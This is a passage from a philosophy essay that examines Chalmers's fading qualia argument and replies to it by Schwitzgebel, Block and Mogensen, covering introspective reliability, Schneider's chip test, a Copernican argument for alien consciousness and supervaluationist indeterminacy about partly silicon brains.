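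The illustration makes Chalmers's evidence look stronger than it is, because nobody can directly check an ordinary person's judgments either. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field but guess correctly far more often than chance whether a light there is red or green. Some cite this as a case of function without experience. Chalmers replies that blindsight differs from normal vision in function too, because the information is available only if someone prompts the patient to guess. He says that such cases "cannot damage the principle of coherence", since researchers infer unusual consciousness from unusual functioning. For the same reason, these cases give the principle little support.

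He defends the reliability principle partly as an assumption that researchers need, because a science of consciousness could not get started if people were wrong about their experience across the board. This is a good reason to trust living people by default, but a weaker reason to trust a partly silicon subject like Joe, because researchers could keep studying people without assuming anything about him.

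### Whether to extend the pattern beyond living things

Since the record fits both hypotheses, Chalmers appeals to simplicity. He uses "X-factor" for anything besides awareness that a law might require for consciousness. Perhaps awareness produces consciousness only in Australians, or only within a hundred million miles of a star. Both laws fit what he knows from his own case, but both add an arbitrary condition that explains nothing. He thinks a requirement of cell-based biology is just as arbitrary, and compares it to adding an exception for objects made of gold to Newton's law that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. Awareness, however, helps explain why people judge that they are conscious. Biology seems to add nothing to that explanation, since the same organization in silicon would produce the same judgments.

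In the illustration, simplicity affects a reader's starting odds. A reader who finds the unrestricted law three times as plausible as the restricted one starts by giving a 75 percent chance that organization suffices, and the evidence from humans does not change that figure.

Chalmers also argues that if experience depended on the material of the brain, ours might be changing all the time. The molecules in a neuron change constantly while its function stays the same, and evolution would have favored keeping that function constant but not the neuron's other properties. We dismiss this possibility because we assume we would notice any large change in our experience, but Chalmers says his opponents have given up that assumption. This is a good objection to a view that ties experience to particular molecules, but it is weaker against one that ties experience to living tissue, because a neuron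 stays alive as its molecules change.

Schwitzgebel offers a different reason to think that consciousness does not require neurons exactly like ours. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and most astrobiologists think that complex life has evolved elsewhere. Some of it may communicate and plan as richly as people do, with bodies that work by hydraulics or by reflecting light. He argues that it would be suspiciously lucky if people were conscious and none of these beings were. But he does not think this settles whether silicon chips could support consciousness, because evolution might always produce organisms with some crucial feature that chips lack.

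A critic can also use the comparison with Newton against Chalmers. In Newtonian physics, an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. The true momentum is greater than this by about five parts in a billion at the earth's orbital speed, and by about 15 percent at half the speed of light. A physicist in 1800 who suggested that the formula might fail at very high speeds would have seemed to be adding a pointless exception to a simple law. The suggestion would have been correct, although every experiment up to then would have fitted the law with or without the exception.

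Relativity, however, explains why speed makes a difference, and defenders of the biological view have not yet explained as well why life should make a difference to consciousness. Some of them, including Seth, connect consciousness with the way living things continually maintain and rebuild themselves. Schwitzgebel finds the connection attractive but says that its defenders give no sustained explanation of why a system that did not maintain itself could not be conscious.

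A physicalist may also deny that biology is an extra condition. Mogensen describes a view on which consciousness is a form of organization in neural tissue, much as water is the liquid phase of H₂O and not of just any transparent, drinkable substance. Requiring water to contain hydrogen is not arbitrary, because hydrogen is part of what water is. The charge of arbitrariness applies better to a dualist who defends the biological view. As Chalmers points out, a dualist already needs laws to connect physical processes with experience, and those laws would be simpler if they did not mention biology.

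Simplicity therefore gives the unrestricted law some support, but not much for a reader who takes the physicalist version of the biological view seriously. Chalmers calls the argument from X-factors "somewhat tentative" and offers the replacement thought experiments as more concrete arguments for the same conclusion. These add no observations, but they show that two opinions conflict. Suppose a reader thinks that silicon isomorphs are possible and accepts every premise other than the coherence premise, which would then imply that the isomorphs are conscious. The reader cannot consistently be 90 percent sure of the coherence premise while giving the isomorphs only an even chance of being conscious. The reader has to change one of the two figures, but the human record does not show which one.

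### Experience that people cannot report

Some theories of vision suggest that experience can occur without judgment even in healthy people. One is the local recurrence theory of the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, which Schwitzgebel summarizes. Signals from the eyes first reach the occipital cortex at the back of the brain, where different groups of neurons respond to color, motion and edges. These neurons also influence one another in loops. When someone looks at a red square, for example, the neurons that respond to color and those that respond to shape may affect each other until the brain represents a single red square. According to Lamme, enough looping activity of the right kind produces visual experience by itself. The signals need to travel further forward only for the person to report or remember what they saw.

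Lamme's view conflicts with global workspace theory, on which people experience only the information that the brain selects and broadcasts widely enough to be used in thought, memory and speech. If Lamme is right, a person could have a visual experience that never reached the parts of the brain that form judgments. Mogensen argues that theories like Lamme's cast doubt on the coherence premise, because they suggest that experience and introspection can separate even in healthy people.

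Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), describes a patient, G.K., whose case shows how hard it is to test whether experience and judgment go together. After a brain injury, G.K. could identify a single object on either side of him, but when there were objects on both sides, he said he could not see the one on the left. Researchers scanned his brain while showing him a face on the left that he said he did not see. An area that responds strongly when people experience faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing one. He may have experienced the face without knowing it, or the activity may not have been enough for an experience, perhaps because it did not reach the systems that would have let him report it. Both explanations predict that G.K. will say he sees no face.

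Scientists look for the neural basis of experience in clear cases, where people confidently report what they experience. The machinery for reporting is active in all those cases, so they do not show whether it is part of the experience. Block calls this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. The difficulty about biology is similar, because biology is also present in every clear case. Block thinks scientists can solve his puzzle by choosing the theory that best explains the psychological and neural evidence together. He argues that this approach favors a theory on which experience "overflows" what people can access, meaning they experience more than they can use in thought and report.

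The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. As Chalmers describes it, people briefly see three rows of three letters. They can name the letters in whichever row the experimenter asks for, but then cannot name the rest. In a 1995 paper, Block argued that they experience all nine letters but have access to only three at a time. Chalmers replies that information about all nine was available at first, and that using some of it destroyed access to the rest. He defines awareness by what is available, not by what a person uses, so he sees no conflict with structural coherence. Similarly, he says that when someone suddenly realizes a drill has been running outside for some time, the sound was available to them all along, even though they had not attended to it.

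Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the dispute. Mogensen (2025) considers it controversial but reasonable on current evidence to believe that experience involves activity coordinated across the brain. In March 2026, Schwitzgebel judged that some results fit local theories more easily and others fit their rivals, and that the dispute was unlikely to be decisively resolved soon. Researchers can look for cases in which early visual areas are active and later ones are not. But if a person then reports no experience, a defender of local theories can say that the activity did not loop enough, or that the person had an experience they could not report. In a healthy brain, early and later areas also tend to affect each other, and current imaging cannot easily separate their activity.

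### From small gaps to Joe's error

Even if ordinary people experience more than they can access, they are not making Joe's mistake. If the people in Sperling's experiment experience all nine letters, they lack detailed judgments about six of them, but they need not believe anything false. They say that they saw more letters than they could name, and on Block's view they are right. Their case is an exception to the detectability principle, while Joe's violates the reliability principle because he confidently believes he has experiences that he does not have.

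Block's opponents may have to accept a mistake more like Joe's. Schwitzgebel notes that global workspace theory suggests that experience is sparse, because the workspace can hold only a little at a time. Most people have the impression that they experience a whole scene in rich detail. If their experience is sparse, that impression is false, and healthy, rational people constantly overestimate how much they experience.

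| Case | What the person experiences, on the theory in question | What the person believes | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine letters, if experience is rich | All nine letters | That they saw more letters than they can name | No detailed judgment about some letters |
| Nine letters, if experience is sparse | A few letters in detail | That they saw all nine in detail | A false belief about letters they were not attending to |
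| G.K., if he experiences the face | A face on the left | That he sees no face there | A false denial, after a brain injury |
| Joe, with a silicon visual system | Nothing visual | That the uniforms look vivid | A false belief about everything he looks at |

The second case is the closest to Joe's, but people with sparse experience can discover their mistake by trying to name every letter. They experience any part of the scene in detail once they look at it, which may be why they think the detail was there all along. Someone who assumes that a refrigerator light is always on, because it is on whenever they open the door, makes a similar mistake. Joe is wrong even about his experience of what he is looking at, and further attention does not help him. The coherence premise concerns attentive subjects, so the evidence for sparse experience is not a counterexample to it.

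The ordinary gaps also come with differences in function. A letter that someone cannot name has less effect on their thought and speech than one they can name. When G.K. denies seeing a face, information about it does not reach the systems he would need to identify it. In Joe's brain, by contrast, every signal about the uniforms reaches its usual destination. The gaps therefore give no reason to think that experience could change while all of a person's functioning stayed the same.

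They do weaken one reason for thinking that Joe is impossible. If access were part of what an experience is, nobody could have an experience that was cut off from their thoughts. Block denies that access is part of experience, though he allows that experience may need it as a cause, as bananas need light to grow but do not contain it. If he is right, the match between experience and judgment depends on how the brain connects two different things, and that connection could fail. This makes an error as large as Joe's only slightly more likely.

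A local theory of experience also doesn't by itself imply that Joe is wrong. Lamme's theory describes loops of activity, and the chips in Joe's visual system preserve every loop. If the loops are enough to produce experience, Joe sees the uniforms as vividly as the original person does. He is mistaken only if the loops also have to run through living tissue, and Chalmers and his opponents disagree about whether they do.

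## Whether the halfway subjects' reports can be trusted

The evidence from living people does not show whether a half-silicon subject would judge its experience correctly. Someone could ask Joe, who would say that the uniforms look as vivid as ever, but Schwitzgebel argues that the readers Chalmers most wants to persuade have no reason to believe Joe's answer. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021) first raised this objection in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, against a proposed test of whether silicon can support consciousness. Schwitzgebel applied it to Chalmers's argument in the 2022 and 2024 versions of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*.

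### Trust from one end, distrust from the other

Robot says that it is conscious, in the same words as the original person. A reader who believed it would not need Chalmers's argument, so the intended reader must start by discounting what Robot says. Schwitzgebel objects that this reader then needs some special reason to believe the same words from a subject with slightly fewer chips.

The subject one neuron short of Robot is a poor example, because any experience would probably be gone by then. In the 2024 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel therefore picks two subjects who are fairly close together and further from the end. They could be the subjects at stages 8 and 9 of the ten-stage schedule described earlier. If Robot has no experience, the subject at stage 9 has none either, so a reader who doubts Robot's word will also doubt this subject's.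 The subject at stage 8 differs from the one at stage 9 in only a tenth of the brain and describes the basketball game identically. The reader has no obvious reason to trust this description.

A reader who distrusts Robot's reports still trusts the original person's. Because each subject is almost exactly like the one before, the reader could extend that trust forward along the series. But the reader could also extend the distrust of Robot backward for the same reason, and Schwitzgebel finds nothing in the series that favors either direction. Chalmers needs the trust to reach as far as the subjects whose experience is supposed to be fading.

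Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to assume that the loss would come early, while the brain was still mostly neurons, though it would help him if it did. They also deny that small steps protect anyone from error, since people sometimes fall into a mistake more easily when they approach it gradually.

### A problem for every kind of reader

Udell and Schwitzgebel set out the difficulty as a trilemma. Optimists, who already think that a silicon isomorph would be conscious, can accept everything the halfway subjects say, but they did not need an argument. For readers who doubt that Robot is conscious, whether to trust the halfway subjects depends on their view of introspection, which is how people learn about their own experience.

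Some doubters think that introspection cannot go wrong, perhaps because they hold that a judgment counts as introspective only if it contains the experience it is about. Robot has no experience, so on this view it does not introspect, and some other process makes it complain about its head. But a subject late in the series is built almost exactly like Robot, so the same process might produce that subject's complaints too. Even if introspection is infallible, those complaints could be mistaken, because they may not come from introspection.

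Other doubters think that in introspection one part of the mind gathers information about another, and that this ordinary process sometimes fails. They can allow that Robot introspects and wrongly concludes that it is conscious. If Robot can make that mistake, a halfway subject might also introspect and wrongly conclude that nothing has faded.

Neither kind of doubter has to think that human introspection is unreliable. Schwitzgebel has argued elsewhere that it is highly unreliable, but his objection here would apply even if ordinary people were always right about their experience.

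### Why a false report would be no surprise

Schwitzgebel's crude model of introspection also gives a reason to expect the halfway subjects to be wrong. Suppose chips have replaced region B, which normally supports the feeling of thirst. When the introspection module queries the region, the chips return the same output the neurons would have, so the subject concludes that the thirst is as strong as ever, even if it has faded.

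If thirst requires living neurons, this conclusion is false. The misleading reply comes from copying everything B does, including the signals it sends to the module, so nobody had to design the chips to deceive. The engineers could not correct the reply and keep the subject an isomorph, because a chip that signaled an absence of thirst would be sending something the neurons would not have sent.

The model also explains why ordinary people's judgments about their own thirst are reliable. In a living brain, the signal from B and the feeling of thirst occur together, so a judgment based on the signal is usually right. If the feeling depends on biology, the chips preserve the signal but not the feeling, and the judgment stays the same because it depends only on the signal.

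Schwitzgebel also considers a design in which the module's own state determines what the person experiences, so if the module registers red, the person experiences red. The two designs give different results depending on which part of the brain the surgeons replace. The table assumes that experience requires neurons.

| Part that chips replace | If the module reads signals from the visual region | If the module's own state is the experience |
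|---|---|---|
| The visual region | Joe has no red experience but judges that he has one | Joe experiences red as before and is right about it |
| The module | Joe experiences red as before, and silicon produces the correct judgment | Joe's experience fades or disappears, and his judgment stays the same |

On the second design, replacing the visual region does no harm, and problems arise only when chips are put into the module. Schwitzgebel discusses that case in connection with dancing qualia, where a silicon module gives its owner a different color experience. He compares the owner to someone whose experience of maroon shifts slightly during a blink, but whose concepts and memory are too imprecise to register the shift. The change from red to another color is far larger, but the owner also misses it because nothing in the owner's concepts or memory is set up to track it.

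The comparison is only partly convincing. People miss the change in maroon because it is small, and they would catch a larger one. To explain how someone could miss a change from red to blue, Schwitzgebel has to rely on the new module playing the same role as the old one, which does not depend on the details of either design. In his 2026 book manuscript, he drops the module and argues more generally that in a gradual replacement, whatever causes the subject's reports is guaranteed to produce the same reports whether or not consciousness remains.

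### Schneider's chip test

Udell and Schwitzgebel originally aimed the objection at a test that the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. Schneider was concerned with people who might one day move their minds into silicon, perhaps for durability or backup copies. If silicon cannot support experience, they would in effect be killing themselves, even if the resulting machines sounded cheerful. In Big Think's *Artificial You*, she describes someone who is about to upgrade their mind with a microchip, replacing a part of the brain that underlies conscious experience.

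She was concerned for two reasons. Chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter a great deal for life, so they might matter for consciousness too. People also do a lot of sophisticated processing without consciousness, such as that behind practiced skills like driving, and a silicon brain might do all its processing that way.

In the chip test, doctors temporarily suppress activity in one region of a person's brain and have a chip take over its function. The person then introspects. If part of their experience is missing, they report it and the procedure stops. If nothing seems to be missing, they conclude that the chip can support that kind of experience, and the doctors move on to the next region. Each region replaced must be smaller than any that a theory under consideration treats as the basis of consciousness, so that experience would disappear in small pieces that the person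 could assess. A failed test could just mean that the wiring was faulty, so only a long record of failures would be evidence that silicon can't support consciousness.

Schneider would not trust a fully silicon person who claimed to be conscious, but she would trust someone who had a single chip and reported no loss. The objection applies to holding both views, because the report is the test's only evidence. If the chip in region B sends the module its usual signal, the person will report being thirsty whether or not they feel thirst.

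Schneider thinks that chips will never match neurons in every detail, so a person might have some chance of noticing a loss. To see how much depends on that chance, suppose someone thinks a chip is 50 percent likely to support experience, and that a person whose chip does support it will always report no change.

| Chance that the person would notice a loss | Probability that the chip supports experience, after a report of no change |
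|---|---|
| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 0% | 50% |

The better the chip imitates the region it replaces, the weaker the person's report is as evidence about their experience. If the imitation were perfect, the test would be worthless, because the person would give the same report whether or not their experience had changed.

Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a more modest use for the test. Some theories, such as integrated information theory, tie consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another. A copy of a whole brain might behave correctly but be organized quite differently inside. Replacing one region at a time could help show whether the chips preserve the organization such a theory requires.

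### Whether Chalmers relies on Joe's word

The objection would be equally damaging to Chalmers if he offered Joe's reports as evidence that Joe's experience was still vivid, but he does not need to. Joe is an isomorph by stipulation, so Chalmers and his opponents can both predict what Joe will say. The argument uses Joe's judgments only to show that he would be badly wrong if his experience had faded. The coherence premise then rules out such a subject, and Chalmers bases that premise on familiar conscious beings rather than on anything Joe says.

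Chalmers has a principled reason to treat Joe differently from Robot, because the coherence premise applies only to conscious subjects. By hypothesis, Joe is conscious and Robot is not, so Robot's false reports do not violate the premise. Similarly, someone who hears a recording say "my tooth hurts" can doubt that there is any pain to report without doubting that a dental patient who says the same words can tell when they are in pain.

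Mogensen reads the argument the same way. He points out that anyone who denies organizational invariance already accepts that a system like Robot is possible, so Chalmers's case has to rest on a claim about the introspective powers of conscious individuals.

Someone who thinks introspection is infallible might still doubt that Joe is introspecting. In a comment on the 2022 version of Schwitzgebel's critique, Alex Popescu replies that Chalmers's intended readers grant that the halfway subjects are conscious, so they should also grant that these subjects introspect. This does not quite follow, because a conscious person can form beliefs about their own experience in other ways, such as by believing a doctor. But suppose that Joe concentrates on his headache, reasons well, and is sure that he is introspecting, yet is not. That would be about as strange as if he were introspecting and were mistaken,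 so denying that he introspects does not make his case easier to accept.

Chalmers also does not have to defend his premise for subjects near the end of the series, who are barely conscious, if at all. One clear case is enough, such as a subject with a silicon visual system who can still hear the crowd.

Chalmers can answer the charge that he arbitrarily trusts the halfway subjects while distrusting Robot. The module model is harder to answer because it casts doubt on the coherence premise itself. Joe is conscious, since he hears the crowd, but hearing the crowd does not help his module detect whether his visual region supports any experience, because the module gets the same signal either way. If introspection works at all like this, people are usually right about their experience because signals and experiences go together in living brains. If the two were separated in someone's brain,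 being conscious of something else would not prevent that person from being wrong.

The module model gives readers a reason to be less confident in the coherence premise if that confidence conflicts with their doubts about silicon isomorphs. Their confidence presumably came from observing living people, and the model explains why living people's reports would be reliable even if Joe's were not.

Chalmers could resist by returning to the idea that people do not learn about their own pain as if from an instrument. The coherence premise would then be more than a fact about how living brains are connected. But defending this view of introspection would require explaining why the mildness of Joe's twinge does not affect what he believes about it.

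Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant if the original person, Joe and Robot were all conscious and all right about their experience. He does not think this should sway the argument's intended reader, who already suspects that nature might be less tidy. The argument is still valid, but it is unlikely to change this reader's mind unless Chalmers supports the coherence premise with something other than the reliability of living people.

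### A Copernican argument

Schwitzgebel rejects the fading qualia argument but accepts a similar conclusion on other grounds. In a 2026 draft, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, he and Pober argue that consciousness can arise in substantially different materials. Their argument is about life on other planets, so it doesn't rely on isomorphs, halfway subjects or introspective reports.

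Pober and Schwitzgebel's first premise is that the universe contains at least a thousand behaviorally sophisticated species, meaning species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whether or not they are conscious. In one survey, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilization per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume only one per billion galaxies, which still gives a thousand in the observable universe.

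The second premise is that these species differ substantially in their chemistry. Life on earth builds its proteins from a standard set of twenty amino acids, but researchers have found thousands of other sets that would do about as well by certain measures. Conditions elsewhere might also favor other elements. In sulfuric acid, which is present in the clouds of Venus, silicon can form a much wider range of stable compounds than in water, so living things there might use a lot of silicon within carbon-based molecules.

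The third premise is that some of the species with different chemistry are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel support it with the principle that humans are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness among behaviorally sophisticated beings. They model this principle on the cosmological assumption that the earth has no specially favored position, and they treat it as a default that evidence could overturn. If only 2 percent of behaviorally sophisticated species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. At 20 percent, humans would be less lucky, and at least 200 species would be conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel think it unlikely that all of these conscious species share our chemistry, since there is no reason to expect species with a different chemistry to lack any important ability.

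In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel illustrates the principle by imagining aliens who use a consciousness detector on other species. If most of the species they tested were conscious, they would not be surprised to find that humans were too. But if one species after another failed the test and then humans passed, the aliens would have to conclude that something extraordinary was going on with humans.

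The Copernican argument gives some support to the idea that consciousness does not depend on earthly chemistry, but it does not establish organizational invariance. All the species it considers are alive, so Seth, whose biological view does not require carbon, could accept its three premises and still deny that Robot has any experience. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober also decline to presume consciousness by default in systems designed to mimic the superficial features associated with it. This exception may not cover Robot, which reproduces a brain's entire causal organization.

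Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about silicon chips. Pober would assume that current computer chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to rule out silicon if a system made from it can behave in sufficiently sophisticated ways.

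## The reply that halfway experience is indeterminate

Block and Schwitzgebel defend the possibility of a conscious subject who is badly wrong about its own experience. Mogensen does not dispute Chalmers's coherence premise, which excludes such subjects, but argues that the series need not contain one. He disputes the degraded-middle step, the inference that if experience does not vanish at a single replacement, someone in the middle must have a poorer version of it. On his account, it is indeterminate whether the systems in the middle have any experience at all, and nobody in the series has dim or muffled experience.

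*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) states the replacement argument as a sorites argument, and vagueness is an easy objection to make against that version. The objection is harder to make against Chalmers, because he objects to what the subjects in the middle would be like. Mogensen therefore has to show that vagueness leaves no subject in the middle for Chalmers to object to.

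### A pattern that gradually stops being a brain's

Mogensen starts from a biological theory on which each total experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. He takes his description of this pattern from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who thinks that conscious experience involves widely distributed neurons working in synchrony and jointly representing one coherent scene. Dehaene sees no reason why a machine could not do the same, but a defender of the biological view can add that the activity has to be brain activity. On this view, the original person's experience of the basketball game is one particular pattern of brain activity, and any clearly different experience would be a clearly different pattern.

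As chips replace neurons, the overall pattern stays the same, because every system in the series is a functional isomorph of the original person. Joe's brain never switches from the pattern for bright red to one for pale pink. Only its material changes, which makes it less and less clear that the pattern is one of *brain* activity. If it is, Joe has the original experience in full, and if it isn't, he has no experience. Somewhere in the middle of the series, no fact settles whether a mixture of cells and chips counts as a brain. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other experience.

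Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. He uses neurons only as an illustration. "Biological" also has borderline cases, so people who think consciousness requires living material of any kind can give the same reply.

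### Five places to draw the line

Mogensen needs a theory of vague words to say what is true of Joe, and he mainly uses supervaluationism. On this theory, one can make a vague word precise in several ways that all respect its meaning. Fine, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, holds that making a sentence more precise should preserve its truth-value. So if one permissible way of making a sentence precise would make it true and another would make it false, the original sentence must have been neither. A sentence is true if it is true on every permissible way of making it precise, and false if it is false on every one.

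Suppose there are just five permissible cut-offs for "brain activity", requiring at least 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent of the system's working parts to be neurons. If Joe has 60 percent of his neurons left, his activity counts as brain activity on the 50, 30 and 10 percent cut-offs but not on the other two.

| Neurons left | "It has the original vivid experience" is true on | "It has a dim experience" is true on | "It has no experience" is true on |
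|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 of 5 | none | none |
| 80% | 4 of 5 | none | 1 of 5 |
| 60% (Joe) | 3 of 5 | none | 2 of 5 |
| 40% | 2 of 5 | none | 3 of 5 |
| 20% | 1 of 5 | none | 4 of 5 |
| 5% | none | none | 5 of 5 |

It is therefore neither true nor false that Joe has the vivid experience, but it is false that he has a dim one. It is true that he has either the vivid experience or none, because each cut-off makes one of the two true, although neither is true on every cut-off.

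Some supervaluationists say that a sentence is truer the more of the permissible cut-offs it is true on. Mogensen uses this idea to explain how there can be gradual change without fading. Suppose every whole number of neurons from 10 billion to 90 billion, out of 100 billion, were a permissible cut-off. There would then be about 80 billion cut-offs, and each replacement of a neuron with a chip in that range would make the claim that the system has the vivid experience false on one more of them. The claim would become very slightly less true each time, but the experience it describes would not become less vivid. Degrees of truth differ from Bostrom's quantities of experience, which measure how much experience there is.

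This account preserves the coherence premise, because no cut-off makes Joe a conscious subject who is mistaken about his experience. On three of the five cut-offs, he has the vivid experience and is right to say so. On the other two, he has no experience and so, like Robot, is not a subject who could be mistaken. The ten red cards are also consistent with the premise, because on every cut-off where Joe experiences them, the two cards in each of the 45 pairs look different to him.

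### Whether the jump comes back

Each of the five cut-offs ends experience at a different sharp point. On the 50 percent cut-off, for example, the last conscious system has exactly 50 billion neurons, and the system with one neuron fewer has no experience. The sentence "some system is the last conscious one" is true on all five cut-offs, so a supervaluationist has to call it true. But for any particular system, the claim that it is the last conscious one is true on at most one cut-off, so no such claim is true.

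This looks like the sudden disappearance that Chalmers ruled out. Mogensen accepts that supervaluationism commits him to saying that some replacement ends experience. He says there is still no jump in the sense that matters, because no particular replacement can truthfully be said to end it. Supervaluationism also makes "some grain is the last one needed for a heap" true, but nobody concludes from this that one of the grains is special. That sentence is true only because any way of making "heap" precise would have to draw the line somewhere.

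The comparison with heaps supports this reply less than it seems to. Two neighboring piles of sand differ by one grain wherever we draw the line, so it hardly matters which of them we call a heap. But every cut-off for "brain activity" puts a vivid experience of a basketball game on one side and no experience on the other. Whether this makes indeterminacy harder to accept for experience than for heaps depends on what experience is. If experience simply is a pattern of brain activity, the two neighboring systems also differ by only one neuron, and there is no further difference to explain. If a law of nature adds experience to brain activity, it is much harder to see how the vagueness of "brain" could leave open whether a whole field of experience is present.

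The edges of the zone of indeterminacy are also vague, which raises another difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that people are as unsure when twilight begins as they are when day ends. Yet a buffer zone between true and false threatens to create new sharp lines at its edges. In the example, a system with exactly 90 percent of its neurons is determinately conscious, but with one neuron fewer it is no longer determinately conscious. Mogensen could answer that it is also vague which cut-offs are permissible. Even if there were a sharp edge, crossing it would not extinguish a vivid experience. It would only mean that the system no longer counted as having the experience on one of the 80 billion cut-offs. This is a puzzle for most theories of vagueness, and it does little to help Chalmers.

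### The sentence that grows faint

Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, a single grain makes the difference between a heap and a pile too small to be a heap, and a single neuron makes the difference between a brain and something else. Mogensen's biological theory would then imply that replacing that neuron takes Joe from a vivid experience of the game to none. Mogensen replies to epistemicists, and to anyone not reassured by supervaluation, that such a jump would not be absurd.

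His argument develops the example of the sentence about bright yellow socks, which someone writes in pencil more and more faintly until the pencil leaves no mark. The marks on the paper (the vehicle) fade gradually, while the sentence's meaning (the content) stays the same and then abruptly disappears.

Experiences also represent things. When the original person sees a yellow triangle on a player's jersey, the experience represents something yellow and triangular without being yellow or triangular itself. Mogensen suggests that replacement could wear away the experience, which is the vehicle of representation, without altering the colors and sounds it represents. If a subject near the end of the series still had any experience at all, they would still see dazzling uniforms.

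This subject is conscious, so Mogensen also has to explain why it would not be badly wrong about itself. He relies on the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that when people try to attend to their experience of the blue sky, they find themselves attending to the blue of the sky. Mogensen assumes only that it is rare or difficult to notice anything about an experience apart from what it represents. If Joe's experience represents just what the original person's does, he is right about everything he would normally be able to notice. He misses only the decay of the vehicle, which is not baffling.

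The analogy fits Joe imperfectly because a sentence that loses graphite becomes harder to read and so has less effect on readers, whereas Joe's chips send signals exactly as strong as the neurons did. A closer comparison would be someone who goes over a penciled sentence in ink, stroke by stroke, and erases the pencil underneath. The sentence would remain perfectly legible, and its content would disappear only if ink could not carry it. The dispute is over whether silicon can carry the content of an experience.

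This does not defeat Mogensen's reply, because Chalmers's argument begins by supposing that silicon cannot support experience, and Mogensen only has to show what the series could look like if that were so. His analogy shows that a small change in the vehicle of a vivid content can end that content abruptly, without any special law. This gives it an advantage over Sebastián and Martínez's equation, since experiences clearly have contents, but it is not clear that vividness obeys the equation. However, the analogy gives no reason to think that silicon would wear an experience away.

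Both parts of the reply work better for a physicalist than for a dualist. Chalmers's main reason for the no-jump premise was that fundamental laws do not contain discontinuities. A physicalist who identifies experience with brain activity needs no law to connect them, so a vague or hidden boundary for what counts as a brain does not make any law discontinuous. A dualist needs a law that produces experience when there is a brain, and that law would have to contain either a vague condition or an exact number of neurons. Both look strange in a fundamental law. Perkins argues in a dissertation that strong versions of dualism cannot accommodate borderline consciousness at all.

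### Why the reply needs holism

Mogensen's account is easiest to accept if the surgeons replace neurons at random. If they replace the visual system first, Joe still has all the living neurons he uses to hear the crowd and feel his headache. It seems he must then be clearly conscious but clearly without visual experience, while believing that the uniforms look vivid. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers's argument survives if this description is right, so he has to deny that Joe could lose only his visual experience.

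The denial depends on a claim he calls neural holism. On this claim, the activity that encodes the sound of the crowd amounts to an experience of sound only as part of an overarching pattern of brain activity that binds information from many groups of neurons into one coherent scene. In Joe's brain, this pattern includes the silicon visual system, because visual information still contributes to the scene. If the pattern counts as brain activity, Joe has the entire original experience, sight included. If it doesn't, he has no experience, not even of the headache. If it is indeterminate whether it counts, then it is indeterminate whether he has any part of the experience.

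Suppose the visual system contains a quarter of Joe's neurons (an invented figure). After the surgeons replace it, 75 percent of his neurons remain, which is enough for four of the five cut-offs. He sees and hears the game vividly on those four, and experiences nothing on the 90 percent cut-off. "Joe hears the crowd but has no visual experience" is not true on any of the five cut-offs, so he is never a clearly conscious subject who is wrong about his sight.

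Mogensen derives neural holism from a more familiar claim about experience, phenomenal holism. At any moment a person has one total experience that includes everything they are seeing, hearing and feeling. According to phenomenal holism, the parts of this experience are conscious only because they belong to a total experience. If each total experience is an overarching pattern of brain activity, and its parts are the parts of that pattern, neural holism follows.

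The philosopher Tim Bayne defends a version that Mogensen considers stricter, on which a particular pain could not have occurred within a different total experience. Mogensen's version allows the same headache to continue when the crowd falls silent and the total experience changes. He compares the headache to a sound wave that travels from air into water. It can be the same wave throughout, but at every moment it is only a disturbance in the medium it is passing through.

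Bayne's main argument for holism is that it explains the unity of consciousness, the fact that whatever a person experiences at one time belongs to a single overarching experience. Mogensen thinks his weaker version explains this at least as well. He also reports that Chalmers accepted phenomenal holism in a 2003 paper with Bayne, though with some later caveats. Chalmers does not accept that experiences are patterns of brain activity, but his opponent does, and she can combine her theory with his holism. Chalmers would then have to give up holism or find a fault in the combination before he could use the vision-first case against her.

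Others reject holism, including some who hold the biological view. Block, whom Mogensen calls arguably the most prominent contemporary philosopher with a biological theory, favors a view on which local activity in the visual areas can be enough for visual experience. Mogensen answers that such local theories also cast doubt on the coherence premise, so anyone who rejects holism on these grounds should doubt Chalmers's argument anyway. This answer only partly succeeds, because the gaps that local theories allow are much smaller than Joe's error. Someone could accept such a theory and still find that error incredible. Mogensen also acknowledges a case against holism by the philosopher Geoffrey Lee that does not depend on local theories, though he thinks his own version avoids it.

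Holism has surprising consequences for the biological view. On four of the five cut-offs, Joe sees the uniforms vividly with a visual system that contains no living cells. This means that, on the biological view, silicon can do everything visual neurons do for visual experience, as long as enough of the rest of the brain is alive. On the 90 percent cut-off, chips in the visual system would end his headache, even though the neurons involved in it still do what they did before.

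If the surgeons then removed the visual chips and put nothing in their place, Joe would become an ordinary patient whose visual cortex was missing. Mogensen agrees that people with this kind of blindness are conscious, because the overarching pattern in their brains is entirely neural and only lacks visual information. So removing the chips would make Joe clearly conscious, when before his consciousness was indeterminate, without adding any neurons. Mogensen can explain this, since the remaining neurons would become part of a different overall pattern, but many people will find the explanation as hard to believe as Joe's error.

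### Whether consciousness can be indeterminate

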